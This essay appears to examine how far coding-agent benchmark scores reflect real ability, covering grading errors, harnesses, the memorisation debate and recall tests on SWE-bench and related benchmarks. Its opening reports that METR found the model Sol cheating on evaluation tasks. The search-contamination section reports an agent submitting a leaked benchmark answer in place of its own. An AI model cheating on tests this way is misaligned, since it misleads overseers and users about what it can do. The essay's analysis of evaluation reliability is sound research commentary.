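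None of the three methods measures what Sol could have done without cheating. Counting cheating as failure underestimates Sol if it could have solved the task honestly, and counting it as success overestimates Sol if it could not. Excluding the attempts where Sol cheated would be fair only if it were as capable on those tasks as on others of the same length, and it may well have cheated more on the tasks it found hardest. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. It concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models.

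METR's usual method seems the most sensible for someone who wants to delegate work, because they usually can't use a result obtained by cheating. But it measures behaviour as well as ability. METR notes that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so a developer might raise the 11.3-hour figure by changing the prompt without making the model more skilled.

METR tested Sol under a confidentiality agreement that made its report subject to OpenAI's approval. METR understood the review to be a check for confidential information and did not change its conclusions in response, but it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

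### What the harness adds

The harness had a large effect on GPT-4's scores, and it still affects the scores of much stronger models. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that changing only the harness moved SWE-bench Verified scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* gives these figures as percentage points.

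Epoch AI describes two reasonable ways to choose a harness. A simple one that is identical for every model makes comparisons fairer. A commercial product such as Claude Code better shows what a model can do at its best. But if a developer tunes a harness to one benchmark, the score may rise without any improvement on other work. A company that then uses the model in a plainer harness will get worse results than the developer advertised.

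Agents may take an instruction not to modify any of the tests as a reason not to check their work. SWE-bench Pro's standard prompt includes this instruction, and Datacurve found that Claude Opus 4.7 wrote and ran new tests of its own in 28% of its attempts there and GPT-5.4 in 18%. On DeepSWE, which had no such instruction, both did so more than 80% of the time. The tasks differ in other ways too, so the instruction may not explain the whole gap.

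The connection between the harness and the model can also fail. When Epoch AI tested open models through several hosting companies, some returned empty or incomplete answers, and others rejected requests because of rate limits. An evaluator who counts these failures as wrong answers will underestimate the model. MiniMax, a Chinese AI developer, reported a 23-point difference on tau-bench between its own interface and the industry-standard one.

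### Which way a correction would move the score

The effect of a grader's mistakes depends on how good the agent is. Let p be the share of attempts that really succeed, a the chance that the grader accepts a bad attempt, and r the chance that it rejects a good one. Then

reported score = p(1 − r) + (1 − p)a

If a grader accepts 20% of bad work and rejects 20% of good work, an agent that really succeeds 30% of the time will score 38%, which is 8 points too high. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time will score 68%, which is 12 points too low. As agents improve, they submit less bad work that could be wrongly accepted and more good work that could be wrongly rejected, so lenient tests affect their scores less and unfair tests affect them more.

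A correction also depends on what counts as success. METR's maintainers decided whether they would merge each patch, and their decisions lowered scores on SWE-bench Verified by 24 points. Datacurve's judge decided whether each patch solved the problem, and its decisions would have raised scores on SWE-bench Pro by 15.5 points. A patch that solves the problem in untidy code could pass the judge's review and fail the maintainers'. The maintainers' standard is closer to what an employer needs, while the judge's is closer to what people usually mean by a model's skill.

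Grading errors can also make an agent appear to have memorised a benchmark. For example, an agent might correctly solve 70% of the tasks in both an old set and a new one, with tests that accept 10% of incorrect solutions in each. The old tests have been carefully checked by developers and reject only 5% of correct solutions, while the new tests reject 25%. The agent would then score 69.5% on the old tasks and 55.5% on the new ones. A researcher might attribute the 14-point drop to memorised answers, although the agent is equally good at both sets. Before drawing that conclusion, the researcher would need people to review a sample of passes and failures from each set and compare the rates of grading errors.

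## The argument that models recall rather than reason

A benchmark score can be misleading even when every answer is graded correctly, if the model passes by recalling material that won't help it on other tasks. Gary Marcus and James Fodor have both argued that this happens. Marcus, a cognitive scientist and professor emeritus at New York University, has written about the limits of neural networks for more than 30 years. Fodor is a researcher at the University of Melbourne.

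### The critics' case

Marcus (2025), in *AI Agents have, so far, mostly been a dud*, wrote that the big AI companies had released agents as promised, but that he knew of none that were reliable, except perhaps for very narrow uses. He attributed this to mimicry, arguing that models imitate the words people use when they do a task but have no concept of what it means to delete a database or make up a calendar entry. He added that agents' tasks often have many steps, and each is a chance to go wrong. As an example, he cited a Penrose.com test of basic account tracking, which used a year of real data from services such as Stripe and found that errors tended to compound over time.

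Fodor (2025), in *Line Goes Up?*, concentrates on benchmarks. He argues that models often learn shortcuts that work on a test without learning how to solve the underlying problem, so a high score tells us little about what they can do elsewhere. Put together, the two critics' arguments run roughly as follows:

1. Language models learn statistical patterns from their training data, and don't learn the underlying structure of problems.
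2. The training data contain many benchmarks or material like them, and developers adjust their models to score well on those benchmarks.
3. A model can therefore earn a high score by recalling answers or by using shortcuts that happen to work on the test.
4. Real work differs from the test, so the recalled answers are no use there and the shortcuts often fail.
5. Work with many steps gives these failures more chances to occur, and one failure can ruin the result.

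**Conclusion:** Agents are less reliable in real multi-step work than their scores suggest, largely because their models recall and imitate instead of reasoning.

Neither critic makes the argument in quite this form. Fodor says little about agents, and Marcus's article on agents does not discuss contamination. Errors also accumulate over many steps whatever their cause, so their accumulation alone does not support the memorisation explanation.

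The claim that models only learn statistical patterns is the hardest to test. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus (2026), in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, argue that similar behaviour can come from very different processes. They give the example of pigeons that learned to tell whether a photograph had people in it, and could then do the same with photographs they had never seen. Few of us would credit the pigeons with abstract reasoning, and a model's right answer may likewise not show that it understands a problem. By the same argument, a wrong answer can't by itself show that the model was relying on memory.

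Marcus writes that mimicry sometimes works and sometimes doesn't, a claim that is compatible with almost any test result. To test the argument, we need a more specific account of what the model has memorised.

Marcus's doubts about agents don't all depend on memorisation, either. After agents caused a series of incidents, he published *We must recall open-ended AI agents with internet access from the market* (Marcus, October 2026). He compared such agents to cars with defective brakes and called on companies to withdraw them until they were fixed. Someone could agree with him about the danger and still think that models reason.

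### Three things a model could have memorised

Consider again the kernS bug in SymPy, where a function crashed because it used a variable before giving it a value. An agent's training data could help it in three ways:

- **Answer recall.** The agent remembers the developers' fix and types it in, without working out what was wrong.
- **Familiarity.** The agent knows which file contains kernS and how SymPy's developers usually write such functions, but still has to find the fault.
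- **Narrow pattern matching.** The agent has learned that this kind of error usually goes away if it sets the variable to some value at the start. That would stop the crash, but the result would be wrong if the variable had no value because the function had skipped a necessary step.

In January 2026, Marcus wrote in *Let’s be honest, Generative AI isn’t going all that well* that "a large fraction of what LLMs do is mostly just memorization", which sounds like answer recall. But in a New Year interview with the South Korean newspaper 아시아경제 (Asia Business Daily), he said that models do not simply copy, and described an advanced form of imitation that tends to go wrong in situations that are rare in the training data. This description is closer to narrow pattern matching.

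François Chollet, who created the ARC puzzles for testing AI, expressed a similar view in a 2024 comment that Willison (2024) quotes. He described a language model as a curve fitted to a very large dataset, which works by memorisation and interpolation. Interpolation means estimating values between known points, such as the temperature at 10:30 from measurements at 10:00 and 11:00. Chollet argued that memorisation and interpolation are enough for known tasks, but not for adapting to new ones.

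Fodor distinguishes memorising a benchmark's answers from learning regularities in its example problems. He argues that the second can also raise a model's score without improving its reasoning. His clearest evidence is an experiment that tested BERT, an early language model, on logical deduction problems. BERT was nearly perfect on problems generated by the same method as its training problems. Its accuracy dropped sharply when the test problems came from the same range of possible problems but were generated by a different method, and it was close to chance on the harder ones. The researchers traced the drop to statistical quirks in the training problems that BERT had relied on and that the other set lacked.

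This kind of failure could persist even if every benchmark task were removed from the training data. A developer might also cause it without training on the benchmark, by trying many versions of a model and keeping the one that scores best.

### What each version predicts

The three versions lead to different predictions. The last row of the table, for comparison, describes an agent that relies only on general skill.

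| | Asked for the answer directly | Familiar task disguised | New task | Same task repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer recall | Reproduces the particular solution | Does worse once it no longer recognises the task | Does worse, even in familiar projects | Usually gets the same result, if its recall is firm |
| Familiarity | Knows the right files and names, but not the solution | Does worse when names and layout change | Does as well in familiar projects, worse in others | Succeeds more often, but results can still vary |
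| Narrow pattern matching | Shows no knowledge of the solution | Does worse when the change breaks the pattern | Does as well on typical tasks, worse on unusual ones | Tends to repeat the same mistake |
| General skill | Shows no knowledge of the solution | Does about as well | Does about as well on equally hard tasks | Results can vary by chance |

The evidence people cite most often is that models do worse on new tasks. Fodor, for example, reports that GPT-4 correctly answered 65% of the physics questions in the public part of the SciEval benchmark but only 26% of newly generated ones, and he takes this as a sign of extensive contamination. But such a drop fits all three versions, and it could also mean that the new tasks are harder.

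Combining tests helps distinguish answer recall from familiarity. If an agent fixes new SymPy bugs as well as old ones, but does worse on equally difficult bugs in a private company's code, the gap is probably due to familiarity with SymPy rather than answer recall. If it also does worse on the new SymPy bugs than on the old ones, and can recite the old fixes on request, answer recall becomes much more likely.

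Marcus argues in *Further Trouble in Hinton City* that if a system deeply understood a question, reordering the multiple-choice answers or adding a few special characters wouldn't matter. Fodor cites a study in which the order of the answers changed models' accuracy by up to 25 percentage points. This is good evidence that those models were relying partly on superficial features.

Other disguises can make the task itself harder. If a researcher replaces the names of kernS and all the functions around it with random letters, the agent can no longer recognise SymPy, but it also loses names that would have helped a skilled programmer who had never seen the project. The agent might then do worse for reasons unrelated to memorisation.

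Researchers can also remove information a model needs to answer a question. Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite a study in which medical models stayed accurate without key inputs. General skill can't supply the missing information, so the models must have picked up the answers, or clues to them, in some other way.

### How researchers measure memorisation

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, objected to Marcus's account, arguing that a model stores no text, only weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts. In *Deconstructing Geoffrey Hinton's weakest argument*, Marcus agreed that models don't literally store their training text, but argued that they break it into many small pieces spread across the network and can sometimes reassemble them almost exactly. He pointed to the *New York Times* lawsuit against OpenAI, which includes about a hundred examples of ChatGPT reproducing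 long passages from brief prompts.

Later models can do this too. In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper, Koyejo and Liang tested commercial models. According to a report in *The Atlantic*, which the copyright blogger Kip Currier reposted, they found that versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok could reproduce long excerpts from some of the books in their training data.

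Researchers usually test for memorisation by giving a model the start of a passage from its training data and checking whether it continues word for word. Carlini, Ippolito and colleagues (2022) used tests like this in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* and found that models were more likely to memorise passages that appeared many times in the training data, and that larger models memorised more. Repetition has this effect because each time a passage comes up in training, the model's parameters shift slightly towards predicting it.

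Once the developers of a popular project such as SymPy merge a bug fix, it appears in every later release and in every copy that other programmers make. A model could therefore be trained on the corrected code many times even if the model's developer had excluded SWE-bench from the training data. But the corrected code doesn't show what the bug was, so the model would still have to connect it with the issue.

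A word-for-word test can miss memorisation when a model remembers the idea of a fix but writes it with different variable names. It can also find memorisation where there is none, because a one-line fix may be the only sensible way to solve the problem. To allow for this, researchers can compare the model with a similar one that has never seen the text:

memorised bits ≈ log₂(q / r)

Here q is the probability that the tested model gives to the exact text, and r is the probability that the comparison model gives it. Suppose the comparison model gives a particular fix a probability of 1 in 1,000,000, and the tested model gives it 1 in 2. The ratio is 500,000, so the tested model has memorised about 19 bits. If the fix is so obvious that both models give it a probability of 1 in 2, the result is zero bits, even though either model would often write it.

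*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) uses a measure of this general kind to estimate how many bits a model can store per parameter. Random data are useful for this because they contain no patterns to learn, so a model can get better at predicting them only by memorising them. *Does Your Model Generalize or Memorize*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that models with more parameters copy more bits from their training data.

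### How much a model has room to store

We can set an upper limit on memorisation without knowing exactly how models store text. In an invented but realistic example, a model has 100 billion parameters, each stored as a 16-bit number. It takes up 1.6 trillion bits, or 200 gigabytes, so it can't hold more information than that. Its developer trained it on 10 trillion tokens, the short pieces of text that models process. At about four characters per token and one byte per character, the training data take up 40,000 gigabytes, 200 times as much as the model. Even if good compression reduced the text to a tenth of its size, it would still be 20 times the size of the model.

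Most of the training text therefore can't be in the model word for word. To predict the rest of that text well, the model has to rely on patterns that many documents share. In May 2026, Marcus wrote in *The Pope appears to understand AI better than Geoffrey Hinton does* that a language model "effectively memorizes the entire internet". That can't be literally true of a model this size, and the word "effectively" leaves it unclear how much he thinks the model retains.

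A benchmark, however, takes up very little space. If the 500 fixes in SWE-bench Verified average 33 lines, as those in the original SWE-bench do, and each line has 40 characters, they total 660,000 characters. That is about 0.66 megabytes, or about 1/300,000 of the model's size. Morris and colleagues measured a practical capacity well below the 16-bit ceiling, but even a tenth of the ceiling would leave plenty of room for the fixes.

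Partial memories need even less storage. To remember which of a project's 3,000 files contains the bug, a model needs log₂(3,000), or about 12 bits. For 500 tasks, that is about 6,000 bits, less than a kilobyte, and it could let an agent skip much of its searching.

The arithmetic shows only that a model could store the answers. Developers don't choose which passages a model retains, and it may not retain a fix that appears once in 10 trillion tokens well enough to use it. Researchers have to test a model to find out whether it has stored the answers.

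More recently, Hinton has objected to the claim that models *just* regurgitate their training data. TraeAI's *Geoffrey Hinton's Response to Gary Marcus* (2026) reproduces a post in which he calls this claim stupid and quotes Marcus as having said of such a system, "It gloms on to different clusters of text. That is all." The limited space supports Hinton on this point, but it doesn't show whether the patterns a model has learned amount to reasoning or to the shortcuts that Fodor describes.

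### Learning methods instead of answers

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), Ruis, Mozes and colleagues estimated which training documents had most influenced a model's answers. These documents often contained the answer when the question was factual, but for reasoning questions they tended to show how to solve problems of that kind, for example with a formula or a piece of code.

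If coding agents work in the same way, they fix bugs mainly by using methods learned from many other bugs. The finding is evidence against the idea that models generally reason by recalling answers. It is weaker evidence about SWE-bench, because the questions were much shorter than software tasks, and a model that usually applies methods could still recall the fix for a famous bug.

Ruis and colleagues' findings also don't rule out narrow pattern matching. Fodor accepts that models learn from worked solutions, but argues that they match and combine the steps they have seen without learning why those steps work. If he is right, a model could learn a method from thousands of documents and still apply it to the wrong problem. The findings show where a method came from, but to learn how far it extends, we have to give the model problems that differ from those in the documents.

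Fodor also doubts that a model's answer always comes from its written reasoning. In one study he cites, researchers inserted a mistake near the start of the reasoning, and on seven of eight tasks the model gave the same answer more than 60% of the time. In another, training a model with step-by-step reasoning raised its accuracy on an arithmetic task from 79% to 95%, but meaningless filler in place of the reasoning raised it to 94%.

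These results are good reason not to take a model's explanation at face value, but they don't show that it recalled the answer. The filler contained no information, so the improvement may have come from the extra computation. Reasoning before answering also helped models in Sinha and colleagues' running-total experiment, where recall was impossible.

### Knowledge as part of expertise

An agent's familiarity with a project isn't necessarily a reason to discount its score. A SymPy maintainer would also know where to find kernS, and we would call that experience. Professionals rely on remembered cases and standard methods. Sun and colleagues concluded that agents failed *Agents' Last Exam* largely because they lacked specialist knowledge, so a test that removed every advantage of knowledge would leave out much of what makes someone good at a job.

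Fodor points out that practising for an IQ test raises a person's score but makes the test a worse predictor of how they will do on other tasks. He thinks the problem is likely to be greater for models, because developers can adapt them to a test much more thoroughly than a person could prepare for one.

Both comparisons seem right, but they apply to different users. A company that builds websites with Django will benefit from an agent's familiarity with Django, and since nearly half of SWE-bench Verified comes from that project, the score may predict the agent's usefulness there fairly well. A bank with millions of lines of private code benefits much less from that familiarity, so the same score could overstate the agent's usefulness to the bank even if the agent had memorised no fixes.

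### Failures that later models overcame

Critics often support their case with lists of simple mistakes, many of which later models no longer make. In January 2020, Marcus published a set of easy problems that OpenAI's GPT-2 got wrong. Its successor, GPT-3, solved most of them. He then published 15 problems that GPT-3 got wrong, and GPT-4 solved most of those.

This record is less damaging than it looks, because Marcus had put the problems on the public internet, where developers collect training data, so later models could have learned the answers from his articles. That defence is weaker for his criticism of ChatGPT's free version, which ran GPT-4o and left several states out of a table of US states. OpenAI's paid reasoning model, o1, was already on sale when he published the criticism, so it could not have learned from it. Given the same request, o1 listed all 50. It also correctly counted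 the vowels in each state's name, a variation on another of his questions. Listing the states still takes a lot of recall, so the example is stronger evidence of better reliability than of better reasoning.

Some of Fodor's own evidence suggests that reasoning models are less fragile. In a study of arithmetic problems, irrelevant information lowered models' accuracy by up to 65 percentage points, but it lowered the accuracy of o1-preview, an early version of o1, by only 17. A 17-point drop is still a serious weakness. When Fodor wrote in February 2025, he could find no significant evaluation of reasoning models, so his doubts about them were largely a prediction.

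He was also unconvinced by the high score of OpenAI's o3 on Chollet's ARC puzzles, because OpenAI had trained o3 on the public ones. Chollet called the result a breakthrough, despite his earlier comments about memorisation. They disagree about what it means to train on public examples. Each ARC puzzle has its own hidden rule, so knowing the answer to one shouldn't reveal the answer to another. But practice could still teach a model what kinds of rule to expect, which would help it on ARC but perhaps not on other tasks.

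Marcus's forecasts about work have a mixed record. In January 2026, he cited the early 2.5% result on the Remote Labor Index as evidence that models still add little measurable value. In May, he predicted in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos would score under 20%, and perhaps under 10%. Another Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5, reached 15.8% later that year. That was above the early result but still under 20%, and the agent failed at most of the work.

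In the same article, Marcus attributes much of agents' recent progress to tools such as code interpreters and verification software. He suggests that these techniques work best in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the result. This explanation leads to a different prediction from memorisation. An agent that succeeds by recalling answers should struggle with new coding tasks, but one that succeeds because it can run its code, see it fail and try again should do well on them, provided it has a way to check its work.

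## Can models reproduce benchmark answers from memory?

A model that has memorised a bug fix should be able to produce it without seeing the code. Researchers can therefore test for recall by giving a model too little information to solve a task and checking whether it produces the answer anyway. The model might receive only the bug report, part of a sentence from it, or the task's ID, rather than the full report and a copy of the project.

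A correct answer is weak evidence of recall if the model could have guessed it. A good programmer could guess the kernS repair from the error message, but not the exact words of the developers' comment above the faulty line.

### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI began its February 2026 audit because progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the benchmark was the cause, OpenAI examined the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked any fault they reported.

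At least 59.4% of these tasks, or about 82, had faults that made them extremely difficult or impossible even for the best model or a person. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required particular details of the code. For example, the tests for one task loaded a function called get_annotation, whose name the task description never mentions. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out. One SymPy task describes a single bug, but its tests cover three, because the developers had fixed all three at once. The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

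The 59.4% figure applies only to tasks that o3 had difficulty solving. Still, 82 tasks are 16.4% of the whole benchmark. An agent that solved every other task and none of these would score 83.6%, and the best models were already close to that.

OpenAI then looked for memorised answers. It had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each of the 500 tasks. OpenAI gave GPT-5 the task's ID, description, tests and gold patch, and 15 turns to draw out as much information as it could. GPT-5 could reword its questions, change the tested model's instructions, or write the opening words of that model's reply. After each turn, a judge model rated how much new information about the task the tested model had revealed. Another judge checked that GPT-5 had not given too much away, and people reviewed the examples OpenAI published.

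In the clearest example, Gemini 3 Flash was given only the ID of a Django task. It described the bug, which let usernames end with a line break, and wrote out the fix with the correct line numbers. The ID contains no information about the bug, so Gemini must have recalled the answer.

GPT-5.2 received the ID of another Django task and a hint that something "shouldn't make a database query when username is None". It named the right function and wrote the two lines the developers had added, which make the function stop if the username or password is missing. OpenAI calls this the exact gold patch, but GPT-5.2 put the lines in the wrong place. The developers' code first checks whether the username has arrived under another name, such as an email address. GPT-5.2's version would stop before that check and could lock some users out. The example shows that a model can remember a fix imperfectly,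 though an agent that could read and run the code might notice the mistake.

Claude Opus 4.5 answered a question about Astropy, a library for astronomers, by naming the file and function and quoting a comment and the four lines of code below it. The fix deletes the comment and those four lines, but they were in Astropy before the fix, so Opus could have learned them from any older copy of the project. The example shows that Opus knows Astropy very well, but it is weaker evidence that Opus remembered the fix.

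OpenAI concluded that all three models had seen at least some of the tasks and solutions in training, but it did not publish how many tasks each model recalled, so we can't tell how much any of them had memorised. The same method found rarer and milder cases on SWE-bench Pro, where no model reproduced a complete gold patch.

A weakness of this method is that GPT-5 knew the answers and might have given away a clue that the judge missed. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) reduces this risk by having people reveal the bug report piece by piece and check whether the model mentions anything they have not yet shown it.

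### How memory helps with unfair tests

OpenAI first suspected contamination when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. One of them involves changing Django's forms. Its tests require a new setting called "edit_only", but the description doesn't mention that name. A skilled programmer could add a setting that did the same job and still fail because they gave it another name.

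GPT-5.2 used the right name, edit_only. In its reasoning, it wrote that edit_only had perhaps been added around Django 4.1 or 4.2, information that appears in Django's release notes. This is more informative than a quiz answer, because GPT-5.2 recalled the name while solving the task and would probably have failed without it.

Memory added 6.2 percentage points to GPT-5.2's score if it was the only reason the model passed all 31 tasks. But OpenAI published the model's reasoning for only one of these tasks, and GPT-5.2 may have passed others by following the project's naming conventions. Memory could also have helped on tasks with fair tests, which this figure leaves out.

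Unfair tests matter most when scores are already high. Suppose two equally skilled models each solve 400 of the 418 tasks outside OpenAI's faulty group. One solves none of the 82 faulty tasks, while the other remembers enough names to pass 20 of them. Their scores are 80% and 84%, and the 4-point difference comes entirely from memory. This supports OpenAI's claim that further gains on the benchmark increasingly reflected exposure to it. But the faulty tasks can't explain most of the earlier progress, because passing all 82 would add only 16.4 points, about a third of the rise from 33.2% to 80.9%.

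### Naming the faulty file

OpenAI's examples show that recall happens but not how common it is. In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025) ran a simpler test on a larger scale. They gave ten models the name of a project and the text of a bug report, but not the project's code or a list of its files, and asked which file needed changing. An answer counted as correct if it exactly matched one of the files in the gold patch.

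OpenAI's o3 did best, naming a correct file for 76% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. For projects outside SWE-bench, the abstract gives a maximum of 53%, but the bar chart shows 56%. The table averages the chart's figures for all ten models. The right-hand column leaves out reports that contained a file path or an import statement, a line of code that can reveal part of the path.

| Source of the bug reports | All reports | Without paths or imports |
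|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 67.0% | 58.5% |
| Rest of SWE-bench | 63.5% | 56.8% |
| Newer issues, same projects | 50.0% | 39.0% |
| Other popular projects | 50.4% | 37.4% |

The models did much better on the old SWE-bench tasks than on newer issues from the same projects. Knowing how those projects were organised should have helped about equally with both, so the gap suggests that the models had some memory of the particular bugs. They did no better on the newer issues than on tasks from other popular projects, such as NumPy and pandas. But they probably know those projects well too, so this comparison doesn't rule out a benefit from familiarity.

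Liang and colleagues also argue that models were especially exposed to the 500 Verified tasks. The evidence for this is weaker, because models' averages on them are only 2 to 4 points higher than on the rest of SWE-bench, and OpenAI had selected the Verified tasks partly for their clear descriptions. The newer issues may also be harder, since a bug that goes unnoticed until a project is mature could be difficult to trace from a description.

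In another experiment, Liang and colleagues deleted the functions that the gold patch changes and asked eight models to rewrite them from the bug report and the rest of the file. They then measured the share of five-token sequences in each model's code that also appeared in the developers' version. For Claude Opus 4, the share was 34.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 18.2% on newer issues from the same projects. For o3-mini, it was 3.6% on SWE-bench Verified, so models differ greatly in how closely they reproduce the original code.

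In the final test, models saw the code just before each change and had to continue it. Claude Opus 4 reproduced at least one change exactly in 31.6% of tasks, and o3-mini did so in 11.7%. However, the test covered only SWE-bench Verified. Some changes are short and predictable, so without a comparison set we can't tell how many matches were guesses.

Prathifkumar, Mathews and Nagappan (2025), in *Does SWE-Bench-Verified Test Agent Ability or Model Memory?*, repeated the file-naming test with two Claude models. They compared SWE-bench Verified with BeetleBox, a collection of bugs from other projects, and with newer tasks from SWE-rebench. They also ran a version that gave the model a list of the project's files. The table shows how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet named at least one correct file.

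| Source of the bug reports | Report only | Report and file list |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 72.8% | 83.6% |
| BeetleBox | 43.0% | 68.6% |
| SWE-rebench, January 2025 | 34.9% | 87.2% |
| SWE-rebench, September 2025 | 34.0% | 74.0% |

Without the list, Claude did far better on SWE-bench Verified than on anything else. With the list, the gap narrowed, and Claude did slightly better on the January 2025 tasks than on SWE-bench Verified. Much of its advantage seems to have come from knowing file names, which an agent in an ordinary run can look up in seconds. The advantage could therefore be much smaller in a real run than in this test.

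The gap remained large when Prathifkumar and colleagues required the model to name every file in the fix. Even with the list, Claude 3.5 named them all for 76% of SWE-bench Verified tasks and at most 43% of the others. But SWE-bench fixes usually change only one or two files, and a larger number of files is harder to name completely. The researchers did not adjust for this difference.

### Rebuilding whole programs

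Those experiments used older models and short pieces of text. *E2E-SWE* (Ding, Bi and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on much larger pieces of code. Each of its 186 tasks is based on a public GitHub project. The agent receives a written specification and an empty folder, and must build the whole program. It has no network access, so it can't download the original. Hidden tests, which the researchers wrote for the benchmark, check how the finished program behaves.

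To find out how often agents reproduced the original code, Ding and colleagues measured "12-gram containment". They divided the agent's code into tokens (here names, symbols and similar small units), and listed every run of 12 consecutive tokens. Containment is the share of those runs that also appear in the original project:

containment = |G₁₂ ∩ R₁₂| / |G₁₂|

Here G₁₂ is the collection of 12-token runs in the agent's code, and R₁₂ is the collection in the reference code.

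Suppose that runs are three tokens long, the agent writes "total = price + tax" and the original has "cost = price + tax". The agent's line contains three runs: "total = price", "= price +" and "price + tax". The last two also appear in the original, so containment is 2/3, or 67%. With runs of 12 tokens, changing a single name can eliminate up to 12 matches. A high score therefore requires long stretches of identical code, and an agent that copied the program's logic but renamed the variables could score low.

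Ding and colleagues measured containment in one run of each task for 13 models, six of which are shown in the table. The last column compares pass rates on tasks above 50% containment to pass rates on the rest.

| Model | Tasks passed | Above 50% | Above 75% | Difference in pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 67.7% | 25 | 10 | +9.6 points |
| Claude Fable 5 | 65.3% | 30 | 13 | −0.6 points |
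| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.2% | 0 | 0 | None to compare |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 51.9% | 24 | 8 | +5.3 points |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.1% | 2 | 1 | Not given |
| Kimi K3 | 42.3% | 4 | 2 | Not given |

Fable 5 scored 98.4% on one task, meaning that almost all the code it wrote was identical to code in a public project. Eight of the 13 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, never exceeded 34% on any task. Programmers working independently will write some identical code, but the low scores of these eight models make it very unlikely that chance explains scores above 75%.

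Copying did not clearly help the agents pass. Fable 5 did about as well on the high-containment tasks as on the others. Opus 5 scored 9.6 points higher on them, but the group has only 25 tasks, so a difference of that size could easily arise by chance. Even if memory caused the whole difference, removing it would lower Opus 5's overall score by only about 1.3 points, because these tasks make up 13% of the benchmark.

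GPT-5.6 Sol passed 61.2% of the tasks without closely reproducing any of the original projects. A model can therefore do well on this benchmark without reproducing memorised code, though Sol may still have learned how similar programs work. Ding and colleagues work at Meta, whose Muse Spark 1.3 had the lowest maximum containment, at 11.1%. This is a possible conflict of interest, although the measure leaves little room for judgement.

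### Remembering an answer and looking it up

Ding and colleagues could attribute the copied code to memory because they had turned the network off. An agent that can search the web may instead find a benchmark's answers during the test. Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) named this problem in *Search-Time Contamination*, and define it as a search that returns clues to a question's answer because the source derives from the benchmark.

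Researchers tested three search agents from Perplexity on sets of difficult questions, including the 2,500 expert-written questions of Humanity's Last Exam. They recorded every page the agents retrieved and checked those pages for copies of the benchmarks on Hugging Face, a website where researchers share datasets. On Humanity's Last Exam, the agents found copies for about 3.4% of the questions. In one case, an agent worked out its own answer, compared it with the copied answer, and submitted the copied one.

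Han and colleagues measured the effect by blocking Hugging Face and rerunning the affected questions. Accuracy fell by about 15%. These questions make up about 3% of the total, so the average effect on a whole score would be half a percentage point or less. Other websites may leak answers too. When the researchers limited searches to pages from before each benchmark's release, scores fell on two of the three benchmarks. They also tested agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which almost never retrieved a Hugging Face page.

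On GPQA, a set of science questions, agents did no better on the questions for which they had found a leaked copy than on the rest. But when Han and colleagues blocked the website hosting the copies, the Deep Research agent did worse on those same questions. Those questions may have been harder than the rest, which would have hidden the benefit of the leak in the first comparison. The same could be true of E2E-SWE, where Ding and colleagues compared different tasks and could not test the same task with and without the model's memory of the code.

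In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) extend this work to agents that search the web extensively before answering. They point out that such an agent may retrieve information about the benchmark or the background to a question, as well as the answer.

An agent can also answer from memory when it searches the web, so a record of its searches doesn't prove that it found the answer there. The Decoder's *AI search agents often confirm what they already know* describes three agents that answered many questions on the benchmark BrowseComp after only a few searches. They needed many more on LiveBrowseComp, which uses recent information. The researchers who tested them conclude that on the older benchmark, the agents were often just checking an answer they remembered.

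Third, the task itself may contain the answer. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites an earlier manual review of SWE-bench by Aleithan and colleagues, in which 32.67% of successful patches involved solutions already present in the bug report or its comments. An agent could copy such a solution without having memorised it or searching for it elsewhere.

Precautions like Epoch AI's stop an agent from looking up a fix, but they don't change what the model learned in training. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a repaired version of SWE-bench Pro, acknowledges that its own rules have this limit, because the fixes were public before the evaluated models appeared.

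### Whether the agent needed its memory

Recall tests can't show whether an agent relied on memory during an ordinary run, or whether it would have failed without it. The edit_only example comes closest to showing this, because the task's tests required a name that the task description did not give.

Signs of memorisation in an agent's finished work are ambiguous. *SWE Atlas* (2026) compared successful patches with the gold patches for its own coding tasks and found far less similarity than word-for-word recall would produce. This suggests that agents wrote those patches independently. But *BenchChecker* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2026) warns that similarity to the gold patch can't distinguish memory from reasoning. *Cross-Context Verification* proposes that memorised solutions will repeat across separate sessions while reasoned ones vary. This test may work for long solutions, but a skilled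 agent could write the same obvious one-line fix every time without having memorised it.

Wu and colleagues tried to estimate how much scores depend on contaminated tasks. They first tested whether a model had trained on a project by checking whether it could complete distinctive pieces of code when given the start. They then checked whether each fix was still in the project shortly before the model's training data ended. If both checks were positive, they classified the task as contaminated and removed it from the score.

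On medium-difficulty tasks, which take a person one to four hours in SWE-bench Verified, this lowered the scores of the ten leading entries by more than 20% in relative terms, enough to take a score of 50% below 40%. The effect shrank from 40% for models from 2023 to 5% for those from 2025, so newer models seem to depend much less on contaminated tasks.

Even these reductions may partly reflect harder tasks, not just memory. Developers later removed or rewrote the fixes for many of the remaining tasks, and code that needs repeated changes may be harder to repair. Researchers can keep a bug and change the names and wording that would help a model recognise it, since they can't block the model's memory of the fix as Han and colleagues blocked a website.

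## What happens when familiar tasks are disguised

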